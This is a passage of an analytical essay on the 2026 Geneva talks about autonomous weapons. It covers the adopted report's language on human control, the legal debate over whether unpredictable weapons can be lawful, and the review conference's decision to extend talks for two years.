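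### The text agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is not binding, and the United States sought flexibility in the parts on human judgement. The report was not public at first, but UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, now lists it among the meeting's documents.

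The report requires "control and human judgment", reversing the earlier word order. Norway had resisted the change, while Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, the chair says that the report also specifies how people exercise control and which measures help. Neither that summary nor the account by Human Rights Watch mentions the deactivation clause, so neither shows whether it survived. The limit on a system changing its own mission parameters was still in the text hours before adoption, when Türkiye put its interpretation of it on record. Its delegate said the clause allowed autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorised.

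The final version also drops references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, which attributes the weakening of the text to states including Russia and the United States. The December draft had said that states must take its requirements into account at those stages. This is a serious loss for fail-safe engineering, because commanders cannot add a receiver or a self-destruct device after launch. Legal reviews partly make up for this, since they can take place before a weapon enters service, but a reviewer who finds no off switch at the end of development is under great pressure to accept the weapon anyway.

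The report covers weapons that make their own choice of target within a class. In a United Nations transcript of the last day of the talks, the chair distinguishes a class of targets from a specific group, such as a formation that planners have identified. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected in 2025 to a general standard of human control. Its delegation said that the standard was new, that existing law did not require it and that states understood it differently. The delegation preferred to spell out existing law and specific measures that help to apply it. Limits on time and area are such measures, and American policy already requires them. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against vague wording than against a treaty that sets such limits.

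### Whether an unreliable weapon can be lawful

Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. On 3 September the chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the draft as agreed legal language, according to a United Nations transcript. The dispute stems from a disagreement about whether reliability is a property of the weapon.

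Critics of autonomous weapons, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and Human Rights Watch, argue that using a weapon is unlawful if nobody can predict what it will attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The critics argue that nobody can do either with an unpredictable weapon.

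The philosopher Nathan Wood replies in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine who keeps the sand out may still get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory. People should therefore ask how reliable a weapon is for a given task, place and user.

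Wood also describes "predictable misbehavior". An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If it hits a civilian transmitter, its users should have expected that, and the fault lies with whoever fired it there.

Wood is right about averages. Suppose a recogniser misidentifies 1% of vehicles in open country and 20% in a snow-covered village. If 90% of its tests are in open country, its overall error rate is 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), which is wrong for both places. A commander who has the separate rates can keep the weapon out of the village.

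If "unpredictable" covers every detail of a weapon's behaviour, the critics' argument would also apply to ordinary artillery. A gun crew cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but they know roughly how far it can stray, and they may fire if that area contains only military targets. Similarly, nobody may know which vehicle a drone will choose inside an enemy depot, but a boundary and a timer can still limit its effects. The ban should depend on whether users can anticipate and limit the effects, as in the December draft. The critics' case is much stronger if there are civilians inside the boundary.

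However, Wood's rifle is a misleading model for learned software. When a rifle jams, the marine knows something is wrong and can usually see the cause. A drone gives no sign when it mistakes a bus for a tank, and if it has no link, its user may never find out. Users develop skill through feedback, which many of these weapons do not provide. The missile is predictable because its rule, unlike a recogniser's, fits in one sentence.

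Wood anticipates part of this objection by noting that assault dogs and human soldiers are also opaque, yet can be highly reliable. Their handlers and officers judge them by their record. But that record covers only the conditions in which they earned it, and an autonomous weapon, unlike a dog or a soldier, can be deployed in a thousand identical copies.

Wood suggests in a footnote that it might be permissible for a fully autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench without direct supervision, if the weapon is confined to a purely military position and a short period. Wood compares this to shelling the trench, which requires no further judgement while the shells are falling. The ICRC wants the same limits on place and time, but it would ban a weapon that selects the soldiers in the trench as targets. Wood's comparison with artillery is weaker on this point. A barrage can also kill a soldier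 who is trying to surrender, but only the gun crew can stop firing when they learn of it.

Testing weapons in their intended setting would address some of the concerns on both sides. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript from 2 September, Mexico's delegate says that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. According to the chair, the adopted report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement fits Wood's view better than a single pass mark would, but it leaves each government to decide how much testing is enough.

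### Two more years

The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. According to Yeni Şafak, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. UN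 disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a treaty, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Supporters of binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. In a UN General Assembly committee in the autumn, 163 states backed a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could set firm limits on time, area and the number of attacks, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Neither the United States nor Russia joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.
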